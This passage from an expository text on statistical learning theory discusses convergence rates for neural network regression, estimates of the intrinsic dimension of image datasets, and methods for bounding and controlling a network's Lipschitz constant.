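Beck, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2020), in *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks*, include the training procedure in their guarantee for noiseless Lipschitz targets. The total error has three sources: the network class may not contain $f^*$, the sample may be unrepresentative, and training may not find the best network. Their procedure draws many sets of random weights and keeps the best one, with no gradient steps. For one input, $L^* = 1$ and an average error of 0.1, the theorem requires at least 81,313 weights. The number of random draws then contains a factor of $10^{162{,}626}$. They describe the convergence speed they prove as far from optimal.

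Most proofs for gradient descent assume very wide networks. Each weight then moves so little during training that the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights. That approximation behaves like a kernel method, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training inputs, with the neural tangent kernel as the similarity function. Statisticians already have sharp results for kernel methods.

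Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2022), in *Learning Lipschitz Functions by GD-trained Shallow Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks*, treat the case of a Lipschitz target with noisy labels. Their inputs lie on the unit sphere, and gradient descent trains the hidden layer of a network with one such layer. They stop training early, because networks that fit noisy labels almost exactly do not in general converge to $f^*$. Up to constants and logarithms, they bound the mean squared distance by

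$$L^{*2}\,\epsilon^{2/d}+\epsilon+\frac{\text{a fourth-degree polynomial in } N/d}{\sqrt m},$$

where $m$ is the number of hidden units and $\epsilon$ is the error of the kernel method on its own, much smoother targets. The term with $L^*$ is the cost of approximating a Lipschitz function by such smooth ones. With the best stopping rules $\epsilon$ is of order $N^{-d/(d+2)}$, so for $d \ge 2$ and large enough $m$ the total is of order $L^{*2}N^{-2/(d+2)}$, which has Stone's exponent. The method does not need to know $L^*$, but its bound grows faster with $L^*$ than the best possible one. The theorem also requires $m$ to exceed a sixth-degree polynomial in $N$. For 60,000 samples, $N^6$ is about $5\times10^{28}$.

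For deep networks trained by gradient descent, Kohler proves a rate of $N^{-2p/(2p+d)+\epsilon}$ for any small $\epsilon > 0$ and any smoothness $p\ge1/2$. The network is a weighted sum of many small subnetworks running in parallel. The same rate holds if gradient descent changes only the weights of that sum, so the proof does not depend on what the subnetworks learn. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, extend the result to dependent samples, provided the dependence decays exponentially with the time between them.

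Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, replace the sum of subnetworks with a single fully connected network. Their activation must be bounded and have bounded first and second derivatives, which includes the sigmoid but excludes ReLU. They prove that gradient descent and its stochastic version, which uses one random sample per step, both achieve an excess error of order

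$$N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$$

up to logarithms, if $2\beta+\gamma>1$. Here $\beta$ measures how smooth the target is relative to the neural tangent kernel, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel's function space is. Since neither is a Lipschitz constant, the theorem does not directly give a rate for all Lipschitz targets.

For gradient descent, the width must grow like $N^{(2\beta+4)/(2\beta+\gamma)}$, with further factors for the input dimension and the depth. With $\beta = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the excess error falls like $N^{-1/2}$ after about $\sqrt N$ steps. For 60,000 samples, that is about 245 steps, with a width of order $10^{12}$ before the factors for dimension and depth. Earlier proofs for deep networks require far larger widths, but this width is still far beyond that of any practical network.

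In experiments with five input coordinates, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with 64 to 512 units per layer, and the wider ones followed the kernel method more closely. Their theory applies only while a network stays near its linear approximation, and they leave open what happens when it learns substantially new features.

Stronger assumptions on the target allow much faster rates. *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) considers polynomials of a fixed degree $k$ on the sphere, for which the minimax rate is $d^k/N$. The input dimension $d$ affects the size of the error but not the exponent of $N$. For quadratic targets with $d = 10$ and $N = 60{,}000$ samples, $d^k/N$ is 0.0017, compared with 0.16 for the Lipschitz rate $N^{-2/(d+2)}$.

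## Which input dimension counts

If $d$ is the number of pixels, the rate $N^{-1/d}$ is too slow to give useful guarantees for photographs. But the pixels of a photograph do not vary independently. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a test set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels, in which only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) change. The pictures should therefore lie on a three-dimensional surface inside the 4,096-dimensional space. For data like these, the rate in the guarantee is $N^{-1/3}$ instead of $N^{-1/4096}$.

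### Covering only where the data lie

The counting argument cuts the unit cube into cells and records roughly one value of the function per cell. We can leave out cells that never contain data, because they affect neither the training error nor the expected error. When the data lie on a smooth $m$-dimensional surface, their intrinsic dimension is $m$, and the number of cells of side $r$ that the surface passes through grows like $r^{-m}$ as $r$ shrinks, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. The logarithm of the covering number is then of order $(L/\varepsilon)^m$, and chaining gives a slack of order $L\,N^{-1/m}$ for $m \ge 3$. The transport argument gives the same rate, because the sample and the distribution both lie on the surface, so mass moves only between points on it.

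The Lipschitz condition also needs to hold only on the surface containing the data. For example, suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 100x_2$ and all the data have $x_2 = 0$. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ on the whole plane is just over 100, but between any two data points $f$ changes by at most the distance between them, so the guarantee holds with $L = 1$. This advantage is hard to use because an upper bound on $L$ computed from the weights usually applies to every possible input.

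### Three definitions of dimension

Real data need not form a smooth surface, so the theory defines dimension by counting balls. Let $\mathcal N_\varepsilon$ be the smallest number of balls of diameter $\varepsilon$ that cover the set where the data lie. The box-counting dimension is the limit of

$$\frac{\log \mathcal N_\varepsilon}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. A straight line of length 1 takes 100 balls of diameter 0.01 and 1,000 of diameter 0.001, so its dimension is 1.

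The doubling dimension compares neighbouring scales instead. It is $\log_2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest number such that every ball in the set, whatever its centre or radius, can be covered by $\lambda$ balls of half its radius. A curve that winds tightly through a cube has box-counting dimension 1, because a small enough piece of it is nearly straight, but its doubling dimension is much higher, because at coarse scales the curve fills the cube.

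Weed and Bach define a Wasserstein dimension that accounts for how the probability is spread over the set. For $W_1$ it is the smallest $s$ above 2 for which about $\varepsilon^{-s}$ balls cover all but a share $\varepsilon^{s/(s-2)}$ of the probability, once $\varepsilon$ is small. The exponent $s/(s-2)$ is greater than 1, so the uncovered share is smaller than $\varepsilon$, and moving it across a domain of diameter 1 adds less than $\varepsilon$ to $W_1$. They prove that $W_1$ between a sample and its distribution falls at least as fast as $N^{-1/s}$ for every $s$ above this dimension. For smooth surfaces and many fractals, if the probability has a density on the set and the dimension is above 2, $W_1$ also falls no faster than $N^{-1/s}$ for any $s$ below the dimension. The minimum of 2 corresponds to $N^{-1/2}$, the usual rate at which averages converge.

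The table shows the definitions applied to three kinds of data in a space of 784 coordinates. The noise and the clusters spread in all 784 directions.

| Data | Box-counting | Doubling | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 2 (the floor) |
| Straight line plus slight noise | 784 | of order 784 | 784 |
| Ten very tight clusters | 784 | of order 784 | 784 |

Adding slight noise to data on a line raises all three dimensions from almost the lowest possible value to the order of the number of coordinates. But a moderate-sized sample from the noisy line looks much like a sample from the line itself, so these dimensions are a poor guide to how loose the bound is at realistic sample sizes.

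### Rates that change with the sample size

A short transport argument gives a better answer for the noisy line. Suppose that the line has length 1 and that noise moves each point by at most $\sigma$. Move the mass of the distribution and of the sample back onto the line, at a cost of at most $\sigma$ each. What remains is a distribution on a line and a sample from it, and their $W_1$ distance is on average at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$. Therefore

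$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P, P_N) \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt N} + 2\sigma.$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$ and 60,000 samples, the bound is about 0.004, although the data have 784 dimensions by every definition in the table. Up to about 60,000 samples, the averaging term dominates and the bound falls like $N^{-1/2}$. With many more samples, the noise dominates and the bound levels off. The true distance keeps falling, but eventually only like $N^{-1/784}$.

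For sets of dimension $m > 2$ with noise of size $\sigma$, Weed and Bach prove that the faster rate $N^{-1/m}$ holds until $N$ reaches about $(3\sigma)^{-m}$. With $m = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.001$, that is about $10^{25}$ samples, more than anyone will collect. However, the constant in their bound is about 54 for $m = 10$ on a domain of diameter 1, so the bound is vacuous until $N$ exceeds $10^{17}$.

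For $k$ clusters of radius $\Delta$, their bound is $12\sqrt{k/N}$, valid up to $N = k/(2\Delta)^2$. Ten clusters of radius 0.001 therefore behave like ten single points for the first 2.5 million samples. At 60,000 samples the bound is 0.15, and moving each point to the centre of its cluster, as with the noisy line, lowers it to about 0.009.

These cases all arise because a sample of size $N$ can only resolve structure down to the scale at which a cover needs about $N$ balls. Finer detail hardly affects the rate. Weed and Bach show that, under mild conditions, any schedule of rates that slows down as $N$ grows is followed by some distribution, up to a constant factor. The rate can also speed up. If a curve winds through a cube with gaps of 0.01 between its strands, $W_1$ falls like $N^{-1/3}$ for roughly the first million samples, as it would for the full cube, and then like $N^{-1/2}$. A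 rate measured on 10,000 samples therefore need not hold for ten million.

### A classification bound in the doubling dimension

For classification, the exponent need not depend on the dimension. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, by Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, considers labels ±1 and counts an example as correct only if $y f(x) \ge 1$, so $f(x)$ must have the same sign as $y$ and an absolute value of at least 1.

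Their proof asks at how many points the Lipschitz class can produce every pattern of signs with outputs of size at least $\gamma$. Two points with outputs $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$ must be at least $2\gamma/L$ apart. In a set of diameter $B$ and doubling dimension $m$, repeated halving of balls shows that at most $(2B/\alpha)^m$ points can be a distance $\alpha$ or more apart. With $\alpha = 2\gamma/L$, this gives at most $(LB/\gamma)^m$ points. The bound uses $\gamma = 1/16$, so the relevant number is

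$$D \le (16LB)^m.$$

If $f$ is correct on all N training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected error rate is at most

$$\frac2N\Big(D\,\log_2\frac{34eN}{D}\,\log_2(578N) + \log_2\frac4\delta\Big).$$

For fixed $D$, this falls like $1/N$ up to logarithms. If $f$ fails on some training examples, the bound is the fraction of failures plus a term that falls like $N^{-1/2}$, again up to logarithms. Gottlieb and colleagues contrast this with the rate $N^{-1/m}$ that follows from von Luxburg and Bousquet's method.

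The faster rate is consistent with the proof that no bound for the Lipschitz class can beat $N^{-1/m}$. That proof uses a function equal to $L$ times the distance to the nearest training input, whose small positive outputs average to a sizeable loss. In classification, however, only the sign of the output matters. If $f$ is at least 1 at a training input, it stays positive within distance $1/L$, so few sign errors are possible once the sample is dense at that scale.

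The dimension determines how many samples are needed to reach that point. A classifier that is confident about both classes needs $LB \ge 2$, since its output must go from −1 to 1 within the domain. The most favourable case is therefore $LB = 2$, where $D$ can be as large as $32^m$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 60,000 samples, the bound on the error rate is 0.47 for $m = 1$, barely better than guessing. For $m = 2$ it takes ten million samples to reach 0.13, and for $m = 10$ the bound is vacuous below about $3\times10^{18}$ samples.

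### Estimates for image datasets

To estimate the intrinsic dimension of a dataset, the most common method uses distances between neighbouring images. If a point is uniformly distributed in an $m$-dimensional ball of radius $R$, it lies within $r$ of the centre with probability $(r/R)^m$. The logarithm of $R$ divided by its distance from the centre therefore exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-mt}$, and its average is $1/m$. The estimator treats the surroundings of each image $x_i$ as such a ball. Writing $\rho_{i,j}$ for the distance from $x_i$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, it averages the logarithms over the $k-1$ closest neighbours of each image, then over all images, and takes the result as $1/\hat m$:

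$$\frac{1}{\hat m} = \frac1N\sum_{i}\;\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\log\frac{\rho_{i,k}}{\rho_{i,j}}.$$

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied this estimator to several standard datasets. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the estimate rises from 7 with $k = 3$ neighbours to 13 with $k = 20$. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, it rises from 26 to 43, far below the 150,528 coordinates of each image.

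"The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning" tests its method for estimating intrinsic dimension on dog images from a generative adversarial network, a model that turns a list of random numbers into an image. When ten of the numbers varied and the rest were fixed, the images had an intrinsic dimension of at most 10, and the estimates settled near 10.

Results from other estimators differ, sometimes by a factor of ten. On the pictures of the sculpted face, six of the eight estimators in the *Survey and Comparative Evaluation* give between 3.5 and 5.9, fairly close to the expected 3, but the other two give 10 and 26. On 6,742 images of the digit 1, the same eight range from 7.9 to 84.7. Estimates also depend on the size of the neighbourhoods, varying between 8 and 13 for this digit in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025).

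Methods based on diffusion models give much higher estimates of the dimension. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its corrections point back towards the set of realistic images. The directions in which it makes no corrections should therefore lie along that set, so their number estimates its dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites such estimates for MNIST of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and reports that the nearest-neighbour method severely underestimates the dimension. After similar measurements, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) concludes that real data may not conform to any global bound on intrinsic dimension.

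Dimension estimators disagree partly because data often vary much more in some directions than in others. *HomID* (2025) identifies this as a cause of systematic bias and finds that most estimators do well on simple shapes such as spheres but differ widely on MNIST.

The next table shows what the estimates imply for the rate with the full training sets of MNIST (60,000 images) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million).

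| Dataset and source of $m$ | $m$ | $N^{-1/m}$ | Samples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nearest neighbours, $k = 3$ | 7 | 0.21 | 128 times as many |
| MNIST, nearest neighbours, $k = 20$ | 13 | 0.43 | 8,192 times as many |
| MNIST, diffusion estimate for the digit 9 | 152 | 0.93 | about $10^{46}$ times as many |
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours, $k = 3$ | 26 | 0.58 | 67 million times as many |
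| ImageNet, nearest neighbours, $k = 20$ | 43 | 0.72 | 9 trillion times as many |

A dimension of 13 improves on the full number of coordinates, for which $N^{-1/d}$ was 0.99 on MNIST, but not enough to give a useful guarantee. Even in the most favourable case, $LB = 2$, a slack of order $LB\,N^{-1/m}$ is about 0.86 before any constant factor, and the loss cannot exceed 1.

### Dimension and test error

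Even when the bound is vacuous, intrinsic dimension might predict which datasets are hard to learn. Pope and colleagues tested this with artificial images of two dog breeds, varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the random numbers used to generate each image. A standard image classifier, ResNet-18, needed more training images to reach a given test error when more numbers varied. Enlarging the images while still varying 128 numbers made little or no difference, which is strong evidence that the number of pixels is not what matters. The evidence that intrinsic dimension matters is less clear, because varying more numbers also makes the images more diverse, which could make the breeds harder to tell apart for other reasons.

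On real images the ordering mostly followed the estimated dimension, with some exceptions for small samples. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, found a larger exception by comparing four datasets of ordinary images with seven of medical scans. They trained six convolutional networks to tell two classes apart, using 500 to 1,750 training images and 750 test images. Within each group of datasets, test loss rose with intrinsic dimension. But at a similar dimension and sample size, the networks usually did much worse on medical scans.

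Their explanation involves the Lipschitz constant of the labels. They define label sharpness as the largest value of

$$\frac{|y_i - y_j|}{\|x_i - x_j\|}$$

over pairs from 1,000 images. With labels 0 and 1, this is one divided by the distance between the closest two images with different labels. It was about $2.5\times10^{-4}$ for medical scans and $1\times10^{-4}$ for ordinary images. A small tumour changes the label of a scan but few of its pixels, whereas photographs of different objects usually differ a great deal.

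For networks that fit every label exactly, the nearest-sample argument gives an error of order $\max(L, L^*)\,N^{-1/m}$. Konz and Mazurowski replace the maximum with the label sharpness, arguing that $L$ approaches $L^*$ as the sample grows. Their proof assumes that $L$ does not grow with the sample. Including label sharpness made the formula fit the measured losses better for all six networks, with log-likelihood gains between 7.6 and 13.5. They separately tested a set of skin photographs, and its losses were between those of the two groups.

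Label sharpness cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the formula it multiplies the loss by the same factor at every dimension, so it can raise the curve of log loss but not steepen it. The measured curve for medical scans was both higher and steeper. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that other factors may contribute. The experiment is also a weak test of the exponent of $N$, because for $m = 20$, going from 500 to 1,750 samples lowers $N^{-1/m}$ by only 6%.

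### The dimension of a network's representations

Each layer of a network turns an image into a new list of numbers, called a representation. A layer with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot increase the box-counting dimension of the data. It maps a set of diameter $\varepsilon$ to one of diameter at most $L\varepsilon$, so any cover of the inputs gives a cover of the representations with no more sets. The layer can lower the dimension by discarding variation that is irrelevant to the task. In Konz and Mazurowski's measurements, the representations in the last hidden layer usually had a lower dimension than the images.

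Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, use this to bound the gap of a trained network. They cut the network at layer $j$ and apply the transport argument to the representations there. Up to smaller terms, the result is

$$R(f) \lesssim \hat R(f) + \bar L_j\,C_j\,N^{-1/m_j} + \text{a term for label noise}.$$

Here $m_j$ is slightly above the Wasserstein dimension of the representations, and $C_j$ depends on their distribution. The factor $\bar L_j$ combines the Lipschitz constant of the remaining layers with that of the best possible predictor from the representation. The bound holds for the layer that makes the right-hand side smallest. The noise term does not shrink as $N$ grows.

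In their experiments, networks with a lower dimension at the last layer tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, across five ResNets on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tended to have higher test accuracy, both among ten ImageNet models (82.9% to 88.6%) and among twelve language models tested on whether one sentence follows from another (60% to 91.5%). These are correlations, and a better network may have both a lower dimension and a smaller error.

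In one experiment, narrowing the third layer of a six-layer network from 100 units to 10 lowered the dimension of its representations but did not consistently shrink the generalisation gap. It also raised the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The theorem also has a narrower scope than the experiments suggest. It treats the network as fixed, so it applies only to samples the network was not trained on. Yu and colleagues note that training data would violate the independence assumption, because the learned representations depend on that data. But for a fixed network and fresh data, Hoeffding's inequality already gives a slack of order $N^{-1/2}$ that does not depend on the dimension or the Lipschitz constant. The theorem therefore does not explain why a low training error should carry over to new data.

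### From an estimate to a guarantee

To use $m = 13$ in a guarantee for MNIST, we would need to know that the digits lie on a set of that dimension, or within a small known distance of one. An estimate of 13 does not establish this, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their datasets resemble samples taken on or near such a surface.

Some estimators do come with guarantees. Block, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*, measure the $W_1$ distance between two independent samples of size $n$, repeat this with larger samples of size $\alpha n$, and infer the dimension from how much the distance falls. If the distance is $w_n$ for the smaller samples and $w_{\alpha n}$ for the larger ones, the estimate is

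$$\hat m = \frac{\log\alpha}{\log(w_n/w_{\alpha n})}.$$

The estimate is provably close to the true dimension with high probability, given a number of samples that grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension but does not depend on the number of coordinates. The proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth surface, which is itself in doubt. If noise pushes the data off the surface in every direction, any consistent estimator will return the full number of coordinates once the sample is large enough.

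Samples of practical size can also be too small for the formula to hold. In samples of 32 to 2,048 images of the digit 7, the ordinary $W_1$ distance did not yet follow a fixed power of $n$. It came much closer to doing so when Block and colleagues measured distances along the surface, which they approximated by linking each image to its nearest neighbours.

For a single sample size, we can avoid the dimension altogether. The average distance between two independent samples of size $N$ is at least the average distance between one sample and the distribution, by the same reasoning as in symmetrisation. Unlike the distribution, both samples are available, so we can compute the distance between them. By McDiarmid's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

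$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P, P_N) \le W_1(P_N, P_N') + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

If we split MNIST's training set into two halves of 30,000 images, the last term is 1% of the diameter for $\delta = 0.05$. This bound requires only independent samples and a bounded domain. We still have to multiply it by $L$, and we cannot use it to predict how the distance will change with more data.

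## Finding and controlling a network's Lipschitz constant

Every guarantee for the Lipschitz class weakens as $L$ grows, so applying one to a trained network requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The bound need not be exact, because a network with constant 3 also belongs to the class for $L = 10$, but a looser bound gives a weaker guarantee. We can compute a bound from the trained weights, or design and train the network to keep its constant small.

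### Multiplying the layers

When we compare two inputs $h$ and $h'$ to a layer with weight matrix $W$, the constants that the layer adds, called biases, cancel and leave $W(h - h')$. This difference is at most $\|W\|$ times as long as $h - h'$, where the spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. ReLU and other activations with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot lengthen the difference. Applying this to all $D$ layers in turn gives the product bound:

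$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le \|W_D\| \cdots \|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\;\|x - x'\|.$$

If an activation has a different constant, that constant enters the product too. Luo and colleagues correct the constants used in earlier papers from 1 to 1/4 for the sigmoid and from 1 to 1/2 for the softmax. For ten sigmoid layers, the correction lowers the product by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million.

The product bound can be positive even when the true L is 0. For example, the network $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$ is zero everywhere. Its input layer maps $x$ to $(x, x)$, and its output layer has weights $(1, -1)$. Both layers have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. The output layer stretches most in the direction $(1, -1)$, but the two hidden units are always equal, so their values never change in that direction.

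The product bound's error compounds with depth. The network $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$ computes $|x|$, which has $L = 1$, but its product bound is 2. Composing forty copies still gives $|x|$, but the product bound grows to $2^{40}$, about $10^{12}$.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, describe further causes of looseness. Some units never switch on. For example, $\mathrm{relu}(-1000\,\mathrm{relu}(1000x))$ is always zero, but its product bound is a million. Rescaling the weights can also loosen the bound without changing the function. Since $\mathrm{relu}(100x)/100 = \mathrm{relu}(x)$, we can rewrite the network for $|x|$ as $\mathrm{relu}(100x)/100 + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, which raises the product bound from 2 to about 100.

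Rescaling can also lower the bound. For a three-layer network trained on MNIST, Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling and reduced the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

### Exact values and semidefinite bounds

A ReLU network is linear on every region of inputs where the same units are on. On a convex domain, its exact Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which any of these linear pieces stretches distances. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, $f(x) = \sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{relu}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, the gradient is the sum of $v_i w_i$ over the units that are on, so L is the length of the longest such sum that any input produces. A hundred units have $2^{100}$ possible on-off patterns, about $10^{30}$, although far fewer occur when the input has few dimensions.

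Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant L is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every network unless P = NP. The exact methods that Kuang and colleagues list, such as mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound, take exponential time in the worst case.

Semidefinite programming is a compromise between the exact value and the product bound. It relies on the slope of ReLU always being between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by $s$, its output changes by some $p$ between 0 and $s$, so $p^2 \le ps$. In $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$, let the outputs of the two units change by $p$ and $q$. Both $ps - p^2$ and $qs - q^2$ are non-negative, so

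$$(p-q)^2 \le (p-q)^2 + 2(ps - p^2) + 2(qs - q^2) = s^2 - (s-p-q)^2 \le s^2.$$

The network's output therefore changes by at most $s$, which proves $L \le 1$. This bound is half the product bound but above the true value of 0, because the inequalities allow $p$ and $q$ to differ. The proof multiplied each slope inequality by 2. For a large network, a semidefinite program searches for the multipliers that give the smallest bound.

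On the same MNIST network, a semidefinite method lowered the bound to 17.88 in just under five minutes. Rescaling alone achieved more than half of that improvement in about a tenth of the time.

Semidefinite bounds of this kind also ignore the biases, which can greatly affect the Lipschitz constant. For example, a network can have 100 units of the form $\mathrm{relu}(x - b_i)$, fifty with output weight 1 and fifty with output weight −1. If positive and negative units switch on alternately as $x$ increases, the slope alternates between 1 and 0, and $L = 1$. If all the positive units switch on first, the slope reaches 50, so $L = 50$. Both networks have the same weights, so any bound computed from the weights alone must be at least 50 for both, and the product bound is 100.

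### Why sampling certifies nothing

It takes much less computation to calculate the gradient at many inputs and use the largest length as an estimate of L. This gives a lower limit on L, because the network may be steeper elsewhere. For example, suppose a function on the unit interval is 0 up to 0.5, rises linearly to 1 at 0.501 and stays there. Its L is 1,000, but a hundred random inputs all miss the rise with probability 0.90, and then every sampled gradient is 0.

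Taking more samples cannot turn this estimate into an upper bound on L unless we also know how quickly the gradient can change between them. The estimate is still useful alongside an upper bound, because the true L lies between the two. If they are close, a tighter upper bound would gain little.

### Layers with a built-in limit

Another option is to build the limit into the network. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm during training, so that no layer stretches differences and the whole network has $L \le 1$. Multiplying the output by a constant then gives any other limit. Implementations usually estimate the norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W$ and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that $W$ stretches most. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so a certificate needs enough iterations or a margin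 for the remaining error.

Spectral normalisation controls only the direction that a layer stretches most. The layer may shrink all the others, and over many layers the network can become much flatter than the limit requires. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector. Luo and colleagues describe two ways to obtain them.

The Cayley transform starts from a matrix $B$ whose transpose is $-B$ and computes

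$$\big(I + \tfrac12 B\big)\big(I - \tfrac12 B\big)^{-1},$$

which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, $B$ has a single free number $\beta$, and the result is a rotation by $2\arctan(\beta/2)$. Training can adjust $\beta$ freely without ever leaving the orthogonal matrices. The transform cannot produce every orthogonal matrix, however. It misses those that reverse some direction, such as reflections.

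Björck's method instead starts from an ordinary matrix and repeatedly replaces $W$ with $W\big(I + \frac12(I - W^\top W)\big)$. Each step changes the stretch factor $s$ in each principal direction to $s\big(1 + \frac12(1 - s^2)\big)$. Over four steps, a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

Even with orthogonal weights, ReLU loses information by setting negative numbers to zero. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, cite a proof that ReLU networks under certain weight constraints cannot approximate $|x|$. An activation that sorts pairs of numbers solves the problem. The first layer sends $x$ to $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, the activation sorts the pair to get $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$, and output weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ give $|x|$. The product bound for this network is exactly 1.

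Some designs keep ReLU but place it in a layer that limits its effect. One layer that Kuang and colleagues tested computes

$$h - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W\,\mathrm{relu}(W^\top h + b)$$

and has Lipschitz constant at most 1 for any $W$ other than zero. In one dimension, with $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, it computes $-|h|$, whose slope has size 1 on both sides of zero.

### Penalising steepness

A penalty discourages a large $L$ without fixing a limit in advance. One choice is to penalise the product bound, which can also make it tighter. For example, if one linear layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, together they leave every input unchanged. Then $L = 1$, but the product bound is 100. Training can make both layers preserve lengths, which lowers the bound to 1 without changing the function. Kuang and colleagues prove that this is the only way to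 minimise the bound for linear networks that compute the identity. Their evidence for nonlinear networks is mainly experimental.

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, penalise the Lipschitz constant directly and prove a convergence theorem. Their full objective is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \varepsilon \int \|\nabla f(x)\|\,dx \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{Lip}(f),$$

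where the integral covers the whole input domain and $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. The theorem sets $\varepsilon = 0$. Let $f_N$ minimise the remaining objective, and let $f_\lambda$ minimise the same objective with the expected error in place of the training error, $J(f) = R(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$. The data lie on a smooth $m$-dimensional surface, and the loss is Lipschitz and strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola of curvature $\theta$. Then, with high probability,

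$$\frac\theta2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|f_N(x) - f_\lambda(x)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{C}{\lambda}\,J(f_\lambda)\left(\frac{t\log N}{N}\right)^{1/(m+2)}.$$

$C$ is a constant that depends on the surface, and a larger $t$ makes the probability of failure smaller.

The proof first divides the surface into cells of width $h$. Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but also uses the variance, shows that the share of samples in each cell is close to the cell's probability. For every function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the sample average is then within order $Lh$ of the expectation, provided that $Nh^{m+2}$ is at least $t \log N$. This condition gives the exponent $1/(m+2)$. Finlay and colleagues note that this exponent is not optimal and that a harder proof would give $1/m$ for $m \ge 3$.

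The penalty keeps the Lipschitz constant of $f_N$ bounded, so one value of $L$ works for all sample sizes. Therefore $J(f_N)$ is close to the minimum $J(f_\lambda)$. Because the loss is strongly convex, $f_N$ must also be close to $f_\lambda$.

The theorem shows convergence to $f_\lambda$, which may differ from the target function. If the labels are noiseless values of a target with Lipschitz constant $L^*$, the target has zero loss, so its objective is $\lambda L^*$. The minimum $J(f_\lambda)$ can't be higher, so $f_\lambda$ has expected error at most $\lambda L^*$ and Lipschitz constant at most $L^*$, and the factor $J(f_\lambda)/\lambda$ in the theorem is at most $L^*$. For MNIST, with 60,000 images and $m = 13$, the factor $(\log N/N)^{1/(m+2)}$ is 0.56 before multiplying by any constants.

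The number of layers does not appear in the theorem, because the minimum is over all functions from inputs to labels and the theorem does not involve a network. The result applies to a network of any depth if training finds the minimiser, but the theorem does not show that training finds it.

The penalty used in training was also different. Finlay and colleagues penalised the average and largest lengths of the loss gradient at the images in each batch. The batch leaves out almost all of the domain. The loss gradient can also be small where the network is steep, because the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat once a network is confidently right. They warn that the largest gradient on the training data can grossly underestimate L, though they later describe the same kind of estimate on test data as accurate. For their networks, this estimate was at most 14, while the product bound was between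 $10^{12}$ and $10^{23}$.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, where $\varepsilon$ weights the average gradient and $\lambda$ the largest.

| Penalty | Test error | Largest sampled gradient of the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.07% | 13.70 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 3.58% | 5.22 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.13% | 2.14 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 5.37% | 8.93 |
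| $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ | 5.98% | 4.87 |

A mild penalty on the average gradient over a batch lowered the test error, and stronger penalties raised it. Penalties also raised the median input change needed to alter a prediction, from 0.09 to between 0.30 and 0.52. But the largest sampled gradient did not fall steadily as the penalties grew, so the batch penalty does not reliably control even this sampled maximum.

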